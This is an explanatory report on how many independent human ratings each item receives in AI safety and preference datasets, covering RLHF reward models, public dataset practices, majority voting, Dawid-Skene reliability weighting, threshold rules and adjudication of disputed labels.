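# Using several independent human raters in AI safety training

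## How human ratings train a model, and how often one person decides

Companies that build large language models rely on human ratings to shape what a model will answer and what it will refuse. A rater, usually a contractor or crowdworker, judges model outputs. Each item they judge is a prompt with either one response or two responses to compare. Developers use the ratings as training data and as answer keys for the test sets they use to check whether a model behaves safely.

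Redundancy means that several people rate the same item independently. Each rating costs money, so a team that can afford 30,000 ratings can cover 30,000 items once or 10,000 items three times. Several of the best-known datasets cover each item only once, so each label is one person's judgment.

### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

A language model is first trained to predict text from a huge body of human writing, which leaves it able to continue almost any passage, including abusive and dangerous ones. Developers then steer it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps. First, raters rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, the developer combines the answers if more than one person ranked the same output, and skips this step if only one person did. Third,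 the developer uses the result to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Fourth, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

A prompt might ask which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Response A lists the dangerous combinations and the gas each one gives off. Response B is a refusal to discuss dangerous chemicals. The rater picks A, which adds one row to the dataset: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. From many thousands of rows like this, the reward model learns to score plain safety information above needless refusal. It then scores responses to prompts that no rater saw, so a single choice can also influence answers about medicines or fireworks.

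The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, use for a safety dataset from Peking University:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.9, the difference is 1.1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 75%. A difference of 2.2 would give 90%, and equal scores give 50%.

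Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Taking the derivative of the logarithm of this probability shows that each rating pushes on the score difference with a strength equal to the probability the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice. In the example, a rater who picks A pushes the difference up with a strength of 0.25, and a rater who picks B pushes it down with a strength of 0.75. The surprising rating therefore moves the reward model three times as much as the expected one, whether it was a well-informed dissent or a slip of the finger.

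If many people rate the same item, training moves the reward model's predicted probability toward the share of raters who chose A. With one rating, all the evidence on that item favors one side. The model can still arrive at 75%, but only by learning from many similar items on which different raters split three to one. This seems to work where data are plentiful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked the scores of reward models at the AI company Anthropic against raters' choices. The predicted probabilities matched the observed ones very well for a model trained on helpfulness data alone, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. The researchers claim this accuracy only for data like those in the training set.

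Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They depend on the same human choices, so most of what follows applies to them too.

### Safety labels and preference comparisons

In a preference comparison, the rater judges only which of two responses is better. If both explain how to steal a car, the rater can still prefer one, and the reward model will learn to score it higher even though a careful model should have written neither. For a safety label, the rater makes a yes-or-no judgment about a single response, such as whether it is harmful or whether the model should have refused.

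Ji and colleagues collected both safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. The labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. In some of the comparisons, raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The safety labels, coded as +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, help to train a "cost model", which is like a reward model but scores harm. The language model then learns to be helpful while keeping its harm score within a limit. The same labels can also train a moderation filter, which blocks harmful text after a model has produced it.

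When labelling single responses, raters who would rank them all in the same order can still disagree about where "harmful" begins. Comparisons avoid this problem but force raters to choose between responses that may be nearly equal. In *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from the same family, raters agreed about 82% of the time on whether a response was safe. They agreed less often on comparisons, at 62% for which of two responses was more helpful and 61% for which was more harmless. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so figures near 60% mean that the result depends a good deal on who rates the item.

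### Many raters in the pool, or many ratings on the item

Dataset descriptions often highlight the size of the rater pool, meaning everyone who rates for the project. That number is easy to confuse with K, the number of people who rate each item. If 1,000 people rate 10,000 items and each item goes to one person, K is 1, even though the dataset as a whole includes 1,000 points of view.

A project's total number of raters does not determine how many people judge each item. About 200 people in the United States rated responses for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), but each response had only one rater, according to the paper on its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). MultiPref, a set of preference comparisons hosted by the Allen Institute for AI, used 227 raters, and four of them judged each pair, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for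 Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent ratings of each response. Many open datasets did not meet that requirement, including ones with diverse raters who each judge a separate subset.

A large pool of raters keeps any one person's habits from dominating the data. It also lets a project manager notice if, for example, one rater calls 40% of responses harmful while the others call about 10% harmful. But if no two people rated the same response, the manager can't tell whether that rater is too strict or was given more harmful responses, or whether a second person would have agreed about any particular one.

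InstructGPT, which OpenAI produced from GPT-3 in 2022, is the best-documented case of this arrangement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, which partly measured how well they recognised sensitive content. The contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked model outputs to provide training data for the reward model. They followed written instructions and asked the researchers about edge cases in a shared chat room. Most comparisons had only one labeller, "for cost reasons", although the team was small and well briefed and the work was careful by the standards of the time.

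Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not gone through the screening agreed 77.3% of the time. If a share q of the pool would give the more common answer on an item, two raters who choose independently agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is the same on every item, 73% agreement means q is about 0.84, so 16% of single ratings go against the more common answer. If raters are instead unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest, the figure is 27%. Any other mixture gives a figure between the two. Roughly 16% to 27% of InstructGPT's single-rated comparisons may therefore have trained the reward model against the answer most of those contractors would have given, or settled by chance a question on which they were evenly split.

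Ouyang and colleagues listed the problem among their limitations. They wrote that repeated labels could show where the contractors disagree, and so where no single model is likely to suit all of them. They added that the average preference may be the wrong target in such cases. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, it might be better to give more weight to raters from that group. A dataset with one rating per item cannot support either step, because it doesn't show which items raters disagree about.

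### Where one judgement carries the most weight

Collecting one rating per item can be reasonable when the training set contains thousands of similar items, because the reward model learns from all of them and errors on individual items largely average out. Money spent on second ratings also can't be spent on new prompts. The better use of the money depends on the budget and the data, but in safety work there are often too few similar items for the errors to average out.

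Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use and vary in kind. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. Most of these problems appeared so rarely with customers' prompts that the researchers could not establish significant differences between their models. Anthropic got around the scarcity by asking raters to attack the model deliberately, which is known as red teaming, so its first batch of data had 42,000 comparisons on harmlessness and 44,000 on helpfulness. The later batches, which Bai and colleagues gathered with improved models, had 74,000 comparisons on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harmlessness. If those 2,000 include just a handful of prompts about, say, self-harm or stalking, then the reward model's training data contains very few other judgments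 to offset one person's idea of a good answer.

Errors in test labels are not averaged out across neighbouring items, because the evaluator compares each of the model's answers with its label and counts the matches. In a harm category with 30 test items, one wrong label shifts the score by more than three percentage points. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model that judges every item correctly will score 90%, and a model that shares the raters' mistakes can score higher. Researchers sometimes spend more per item on evaluation for this reason. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' capacity to make their own decisions, had 468 people rate 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 ratings per response, to check an AI judge, a language model that does the rating in place of a person.

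Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of their data. Their helpfulness and harmlessness sets contain about 162,000 comparisons. The workforce changed over time, but if that share held throughout, those 20 people contributed an average of about 6,500 comparisons each. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn one worker's mild preference for long answers or stern refusals as if it were widespread.

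A single rater can produce many comparisons in one sitting. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all of its possible pairs. Nine responses make 36 comparisons, all recording one person's view of one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that these comparisons were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted after one pass when they shuffled the comparisons together as separate data points. They had to process all the pairs from one prompt as a single unit. A dataset can therefore contain far fewer independent judgements than comparisons.

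### What can go wrong with a single rating

Three dangers deserve separate names, since a second rating helps with each to a different extent.

Random error covers misreadings, tiredness and arbitrary choices between two similar responses. Another rater, or the same one the next day, may well choose differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI project on rating summaries, gives some indication of the size of this error. The project's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised the raters' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement with researchers is only a stand-in for being right, but the gain suggests that some of the original errors were random.

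A rater's personal bias skews their ratings in a consistent direction, unlike random error. One rater may regard any mention of drugs as harmful while another objects to being lectured, and each will apply that view to thousands of items. Raters often disagree about refusals. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined items on which raters preferred opposite responses and found disagreements over whether the model should have refused, and even over which of two refusals was better. If only one person rates such an item, the dataset records one side of the disagreement as the correct answer.

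InstructGPT offers some evidence that slant matters little within a typical pool. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was 69.6% on the left-out group, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training. But the contractors had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the small drop is weak evidence about people outside the project. A whole workforce can also share a rating habit. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one vendor for English-language and coding items and another for multilingual items. Raters from the first vendor tended to declare one response clearly better, while raters from the second mostly gave hedged answers. Differences in rater training may explain this, or the multilingual prompts may have been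 easier. If training was the cause, a second rater from the same vendor would probably have shown the same habit.

Careless or bad-faith rating is the remaining danger. A rater paid per task can click through items without reading them, and a hostile rater can mislabel on purpose. Bai and colleagues spot-checked what workers wrote in their conversations with the model and banned a small number for very poor data, but they did not filter workers by agreement. When they compared labels afterwards, researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time, which could reflect carelessness or different ideas of what is helpful. For HelpSteer2, the vendor removed ratings from people who persistently disagreed with others on the same items. That check requires overlap between raters. Without it, a project has to rely on hidden test questions, attention checks and reading speed, all of which an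 attentive cheat can learn to pass.

### Ratings per item in public datasets

NVIDIA used one rater per response in HelpSteer and at least three in HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues engaged about 1,000 raters and added two more to a response when the first three differed widely, which gave an average of 3.41 raters per response. They then kept the three ratings closest to each other, and their filtering as a whole removed about half of all the ratings they had collected.

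| Dataset | What raters judged | Ratings per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless data (2022) | Which of two responses is more helpful, or more harmful | 1, from the person in the conversation | Bai and colleagues |
| BeaverTails (2023) | Safety of one response | About 3.3 on average (333,963 labelled pairs, 99,734 of them unique) | *BeaverTails* |
| HelpSteer (2023) | Quality of one response | 1 | Wang, Dong and colleagues |
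| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Quality of one response | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | Wang, Dong and colleagues |
| MultiPref (2024) | Which of two responses is better | 4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | Safety of one response; which of two is better | People and AI label jointly; over 28 raters in the team | Ji and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Which of two responses is better | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | Wang, Zeng and colleagues |
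| HumanAgencyBench (2025), human check | Quality of one test response | 5.2 on average | *HumanAgencyBench* |

The trend is less encouraging for safety, because the largest investment in second and third ratings has gone to general helpfulness, where a wrong label does little harm. HelpSteer3-Preference is the largest set of comparisons here with several ratings per item. It has more than 40,000 items and over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, but its builders filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before rating began. Raters for HelpSteer2 were instructed to flag unsafe content. BeaverTails is the main exception in the table.

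Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on several datasets and scored the results on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 73.9% for Anthropic's data and 66.1% for the original HelpSteer. This suggests that HelpSteer2's extra ratings helped, but it also had responses from stronger models, clearer guidelines and heavy filtering, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra ratings.

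Older single-rated data are still in use. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trained on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and a 10,000-item version of PKU-SafeRLHF, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Anthropic data as a standard benchmark for alignment research. For the ResponseRank experiments, the researchers had four ratings for every MultiPref pair but discarded three at random to "simulate typical RLHF data collection".

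### How much of the rating AI now does

A growing part of the work no longer involves human raters. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Coyne calls a major new trend, a language model ranks the responses. Early studies found that it matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks, at much lower cost. In the variant known as Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model applies them to each response, so people exercise judgement when drafting the principles rather than on each item. The lower cost also makes it more affordable to collect several ratings per item. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, used at least five different language models to judge every pair of responses, more than the number of people who rate a pair in MultiPref. How independent those judgements are depends on how far the models share the same errors.

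The leading companies disclose little about their preference data, so it is hard to tell how they divide the rating work. According to Wang, Dong and colleagues, Meta revealed only that it had used over a million binary comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, it gave only a combined total of 10 million samples for preference modelling and ordinary fine-tuning. These figures don't show how many people saw each item.

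There is indirect evidence that human raters still matter. Wang, Zeng and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to rate and write data, even though they had the strongest models. They read this as a sign that expert ratings remain valuable, which seems fair, but the hiring of specialists in science or programming is not evidence of who judges harmful requests. Human and AI judgement can also be combined, as Ji and colleagues did in labelling PKU-SafeRLHF. They credit the combination with more consistent labels than BeaverTails had. If models take over the routine items, human raters will probably see more of the rare and disputed ones, where relying on a single opinion is least safe.

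## Combining several ratings into one label

After several raters judge an item, most projects combine their answers into one label, because an answer key or a classifier's training set holds only one per item. The usual method is a majority vote. A project can also give some raters more weight than others, flag an item as harmful even if fewer than half the raters voted that way, or send disputed items to a senior rater. Coyne notes that developers handle this step in very different ways and often explain their choice only partly or not at all.

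### Majority voting and the jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

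With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For raters who are right 80% of the time, this comes to 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6%. Five votes give 94.2% and seven give 96.7%, so each further pair of raters adds less than the pair before. An even number of raters is wasteful under this rule. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on the correct answer for 64% of items and split on 32%. If a coin toss settles the splits, accuracy is still 80%, so the second rating reveals disagreement but doesn't make the labels more accurate.

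The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority label less accurate when each rater is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. This can happen when raters share a misjudgement, such as believing that any question about drug doses is dangerous. The extra votes also make the wrong label look better supported.

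Raters are good at some items and bad at others. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on nine items out of ten, but the tenth is misleading (a threat in unfamiliar slang, say) and they get it right only 20% of the time. Taking the majority of three votes gives 81.7% accuracy overall, and five votes give 85.4%. Adding more votes can never raise accuracy above 90%, because it also makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading items. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a revised theorem with this kind of ceiling as more realistic than Condorcet's conclusion of near-certainty, partly because voters who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent.

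### What 73% agreement would imply

Without an answer key, a project can't observe p, only how often raters agree. Agreement rates a little above 70% are common. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Raters for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset with at least three ratings per item, agreed about 74% of the time. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters relabeled prompts from an existing safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and 27.5% of the prompts switched from safe to harmful or the reverse.

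Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time and every disagreement comes from independent error, equally likely in either direction. The equation applied earlier to InstructGPT's contractors, p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, gives each rater an accuracy of p = 0.84. A majority of three such raters would be right 93% of the time, a large improvement from adding two ratings.

The assumption behind that result is strong, because quite different situations produce the same 73%:

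- Raters might be unanimous and correct on some items and evenly split on the rest. A majority of three would then be right 73% of the time, no more often than a single rater, since a vote on an evenly split item is a coin toss however many people take part.
- Two people who never read the items, and mark 84% of them safe at random, also agree 73% of the time.
- The equation has a second solution, p = 0.16. Raters who are nearly always wrong agree just as often as raters who are nearly always right, and a majority of three of them would be right 7% of the time.

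In practice, some of the disagreement will come from rater error and some from items on which people have different views. The 93% is therefore what voting could achieve under favourable conditions, and an agreement figure alone can't show how close a project is to those conditions.

### Giving better raters more weight

Majority voting gives every rater equal weight, so it can be less accurate than following one good rater. Suppose two of five raters are right 90% of the time and the other three 60%. Following one of the stronger raters alone gives 90% accuracy, while a simple majority of all five gives 87.7%. The weaker raters can still improve the result. If the two strong raters decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides whenever they don't, accuracy rises to 92.7%. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the same comparison for a group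 of five and calls it counterintuitive that giving some weight to less competent voters beats relying on the expert.

The best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is the logarithm of their odds of being right:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving this in 1982. If both answers are equally likely before anyone votes, a vote from a rater who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by nine. When votes are independent, these factors multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each rater's weight is the natural logarithm of their factor, which is 2.20 for a 90% rater, 0.41 for a 60% rater and zero for a rater who clicks at random. Someone who is right only 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so their vote counts as evidence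 for the opposite answer.

The formula needs the true value of p, and an estimate from a few items can be far from it. A rater who gets all five test questions right has an estimated p of 1 and an infinite weight, which would let them overrule everyone else. Yet a rater whose real accuracy is 80% will get all five right about a third of the time. Even 80 right answers out of 100 leave a range of roughly 74% to 86% for p, which means a weight between 1.05 and 1.82. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight is never infinite, but it gives an outstanding rater less influence than their accuracy justifies.

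### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Most projects have no answer key for most of their items, which seems to make weighting impossible. To score the raters one needs the true labels, and to find the true labels one needs to know which raters to trust. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate both together. Their problem was medical, since doctors who take a history from the same patient may record different answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of video clips whose creators used the method, sets out the procedure in four steps:

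1. Use the raters' answers to guess the label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out how often each rater is wrong.
3. Guess the labels again, this time taking the raters' error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose five raters, A to E, each judge ten items as harmful or safe. On items 1 to 9, A and B always agree with the majority, while C, D and E each disagree with it four times. On item 10, A and B answer "harmful" and the other three answer "safe". The majority vote gives "safe" as the first guess for item 10.

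| Rater | Agrees with the first guess | Estimated accuracy | Weight | Agrees with the second guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 90% | 2.20 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 90% | 2.20 | 10 of 10 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.41 | 5 of 10 |
| D | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.41 | 5 of 10 |
| E | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.41 | 5 of 10 |

On item 10, the "harmful" votes now have a total weight of 4.39 and the "safe" votes 1.22. The difference corresponds to odds of 24 to 1, or a 96% probability that the item is harmful, so its label changes to "harmful". No other labels change. In the next round, A and B have perfect records, which would make their weights infinite. The usual fix is to add a small number to each rater's counts of right and wrong answers. If we add one to each count, A and B each have a weight of 2.40, and C, D and E each have a weight of zero. The labels don't change this time, so the procedure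 stops.

The full method differs from this sketch in two ways. It carries the probability of each label from round to round instead of a firm guess, and it estimates separate error rates for each true answer. A lenient rater may miss many harmful items and almost never flag a safe one, so a "harmful" from that rater is strong evidence and a "safe" is weak. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example that translates easily into safety terms. Suppose that 20% of items are harmful, and that three raters have these habits:

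| Rater | Flags harmful items | Flags safe items | Vote on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | harmful |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | harmful |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | safe |

The relative probability that the item is harmful is the share of harmful items times the chance of each vote on a harmful item, or 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. The same calculation for a safe item gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability of harm is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though two of the three raters voted "harmful". Those two flag many safe items, whereas the third rarely misses a harmful one.

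Each round of Dawid and Skene's procedure, which they called "slow but sure", makes the observed ratings at least as probable under the model as before. The estimates eventually settle, but they can settle on a solution that is better only than similar ones, so a bad first guess can lead to a bad final one. The method also assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every item with the same true label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which gives each item its own level of ease and sets the chance of a correct answer to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is the item's ease. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 60% of the time when the ease is 0.2.

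### How much reweighting gains

The gain can be large in simulations. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) is not about safety, but it simulated items that each received three, five or seven votes from raters of varying quality, some of them hostile. Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting. The gap shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without the hostile raters, and widened to between 8.7 and 10.8 when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. That last case is the closest to safety work, where tired raters probably miss more harms than they falsely report. However, the simulated raters fit Dawid-Skene's assumptions, so these results probably overstate its advantage.

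The evidence from real preference data is weaker. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a Dawid-Skene estimate, with ties allowed, to HelpSteer2 and to MultiPref, which has four ratings per comparison. The share of ties was 12% in both datasets with an equal vote, and rose to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 with the estimate. The researchers removed all ties before training. Llama 3 8B trained on the re-estimated MultiPref labels won 45.4% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 43.7% when trained on the equal-vote labels.

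Some of that improvement may come from discarding doubtful items. When Huang and colleagues kept the equal vote but dropped the comparisons that raters felt least confident about, the model won 45.2%, almost as much as with re-estimation. Re-estimation had a clearer lead on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, at 37.5% against 36.1%. When the researchers also gave disputed items less influence during training, the scores rose slightly, to 46.6% and 38.3%. They used only helpfulness ratings and general-ability benchmarks, so the gains may not carry over to safety labels.

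A project with many accurate raters may gain nothing from a method more complex than majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) used majority vote to combine the answers of eleven language models. It cites earlier studies in which majority vote outperformed Dawid-Skene with 10 to 20 fairly accurate raters because Dawid-Skene, the more complex model, overfitted to noise. Few safety datasets have close to that many ratings per item. Dawid-Skene seems worth trying when each item has three to five ratings and the raters differ in accuracy, provided each rater has judged enough items.

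### Where the estimates fail

In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found that most raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, while a few scored below 0.4. Most of these low-scoring raters had rated very few items, so their scores reflected a lack of data more than poor work. Public datasets often make the problem worse by leaving out who gave which rating. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a substitute for the rater's identity. Each of the resulting six "raters" may be a mixture of many people.

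A bias that most raters share is harder to fix, because Dawid-Skene has no source of truth other than the ratings. Suppose three of five raters believe any mention of suicide is harmful, even a helpline number. The first guess will follow the three, and the two who disagree will look unreliable. Their votes will count for less in the next round, and the final label may appear more certain than a simple three-to-two vote would. The hand-worked example has the same weakness. A and B got their high weights by agreeing with the majority on nine items, and the arithmetic would be the same if they were both wrong about the tenth.

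Outside information can help. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine the labels of two language models, with initial error rates based on 400 items that people had already labelled. A safety team could do the same with items its policy experts have settled, although the experts' mistakes would then affect the error rates. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring raters on whether they give the same answer later, when the wording changes, or when the two responses swap places. Under this approach, a consistent dissenter keeps full weight, but so does a rater who is consistently wrong, so it works better as a test for carelessness than for accuracy.

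The method also assumes that a correct answer exists. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place rating tasks on a scale. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement means someone made a mistake. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the rater's own beliefs and experience, and they argue that such items have no single true label. A safety policy can create one. If a company has defined in advance what counts as medical advice, a rater can be right or wrong about whether a response fits the definition. This is enough for the jury theorem because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, people can construct the standard of correctness themselves as long as they do so before the vote.

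Preference comparisons rarely have a correct answer to judge raters against. Huang and colleagues assume a "latent true preference" behind every comparison, though they say they don't mean to force a single objectively correct answer. Their calculation still treats that preference as the correct answer, so a rater with unusual but sincere tastes receives a low reliability score. This matters most when a minority group shares those tastes.

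When an item divides people, even the majority label depends on which raters are chosen. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) asked 104 people about a chatbot's cheerful reply to a user who proposed looking for "the lynching tree". Sixty-one called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. A project that took the majority vote of three people drawn at random from those with a definite opinion would label the reply safe about 30% of the time.

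### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

A majority vote gives every rater and both answers equal weight, but in safety work the two possible mistakes are rarely equally harmful. A filter that lets through instructions for a weapon may do far more damage than one that blocks a chemistry question. One response is to label an item harmful if any rater flags it. Suppose each of five raters independently misses 30% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. This rule would then miss 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of harmful items, but it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, of safe ones.

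A threshold rule lies between the extremes and flags an item when at least a set number of raters flag it. The table shows the results of applying each rule to 10,000 items, of which 200 are harmful.

| Rule | Harmful items missed | Safe items flagged | Missed, of 200 | Wrongly flagged, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 30% | 5% | 60 | 490 |
| Any of five | 0.24% | 22.6% | about 0.5 | 2,217 |
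| At least two of five | 3.1% | 2.3% | 6 | 221 |
| Majority (at least three of five) | 16.3% | 0.12% | 33 | 11 |

Under the any-flag rule, only about one in twelve flagged items is harmful. A majority vote produces very few false alarms but misses a sixth of the harmful items, because each rater misses a harmful item much more often than they flag a harmless one. Requiring two flags produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer harmful items than using a single rater. With these numbers, it is the best of the three five-rater rules if missing a harmful item is between about 8 and 350 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range the any-flag rule is best, and below it a majority vote is best.

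The 0.24% is the least reliable figure in the table. If 5% of harmful items contain a code word that none of the raters know, every rule will miss at least that 5%. False alarms also do harm, particularly in training data, because a model that learns from 2,217 wrongly flagged items is likely to start refusing ordinary requests.

Dawid-Skene estimates the probability that an item is harmful, so a team can set the threshold for flagging directly. If a missed harm is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is the better choice whenever the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + c). With c = 10, the threshold is 9.1%. The item in Passonneau and Carpenter's example would be flagged even though it was probably safe, because its probability of harm was 11%.

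Projects sometimes apply an any-flag rule within one person's answers. Homan and colleagues asked each rater 16 to 24 safety questions about a conversation, and a single "unsafe" answer made that rater's overall verdict unsafe. Suppose one rater thinks a response contains misinformation, a second thinks it is biased and a third thinks it endorses a political position. The response passes if the project takes a majority vote on each question separately, because each objection has only one vote. But if the project works out each person's overall verdict first, as Homan and colleagues did, all three raters judge the response unsafe. The drawback is that longer questionnaires give raters more chances to make a mistake. A rater who wrongly ticks "unsafe" on a random 1% of questions will label 21% of safe conversations unsafe when there are 24 questions.

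### Sending disputes to a senior rater

In adjudication, a more experienced person settles the items on which raters disagree. Kraus and Kroll describe several forms, in which the raters discuss each case until they agree, a tie-breaker judges the case independently, or a project combines the two. For the benchmark in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), raters scored how unsafe each response was, software picked out the cases with large discrepancies, and people reviewed them in a second round. *Aegis2.0* used a jury of language models for a related job, deciding whether the response itself was harmful. Its raters had voted on whole conversations, so an "unsafe" result might refer only to the user's request.

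In adjudication, a more expensive senior rater reviews the items on which two raters disagree, where another rating is most likely to change the label. Suppose the two raters are each right 84% of the time and make independent errors. They are both right on 70.6% of items and both wrong on 2.6%, so they agree on 73% and the senior rater sees the remaining 27%. If the senior is also right 84% of the time, overall accuracy is 93%, the same as for a majority vote of three, but the project pays for a third rating only when the first two disagree. A senior who is right 95% of the time raises overall accuracy to 96%. The senior sees none of the items on which both raters are wrong unless the project also sends up a random sample of agreed items.

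The weakness is that one person decides 2,700 labels out of every 10,000, and these are the borderline cases from which a model learns where the boundary is. If the senior rater thinks that frank talk about drugs is always irresponsible, that opinion will settle nearly every dispute about drugs, and the final labels will look as though several people had agreed on them. In Homan and colleagues' data, the 350 conversations that each had 104 raters also have a "gold" safety rating from a trust and safety expert. Scoring a model against the gold rating measures agreement with that expert's judgement, however the 104 raters voted.

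A project can reduce this dependence by rotating adjudicators, or by having two of them judge the same sample to see how often they differ. It also helps if the adjudicator records an answer before seeing the earlier votes. Keeping the original ratings beside the final label takes almost no effort and lets someone else revisit the decision.

### One careless or hostile rater

With one rating per item, a careless rater's mistakes go straight into the data. Majority voting reduces their effect, but three votes give only modest protection. If one of three raters clicks at random and the other two are each right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time, no better than one careful rater alone. If the third rater deliberately gives the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which is 64% of the time. With five raters, four of them careful, the majority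 is right 89.6% of the time if the fifth clicks at random and 81.9% of the time if the fifth deliberately answers wrong.

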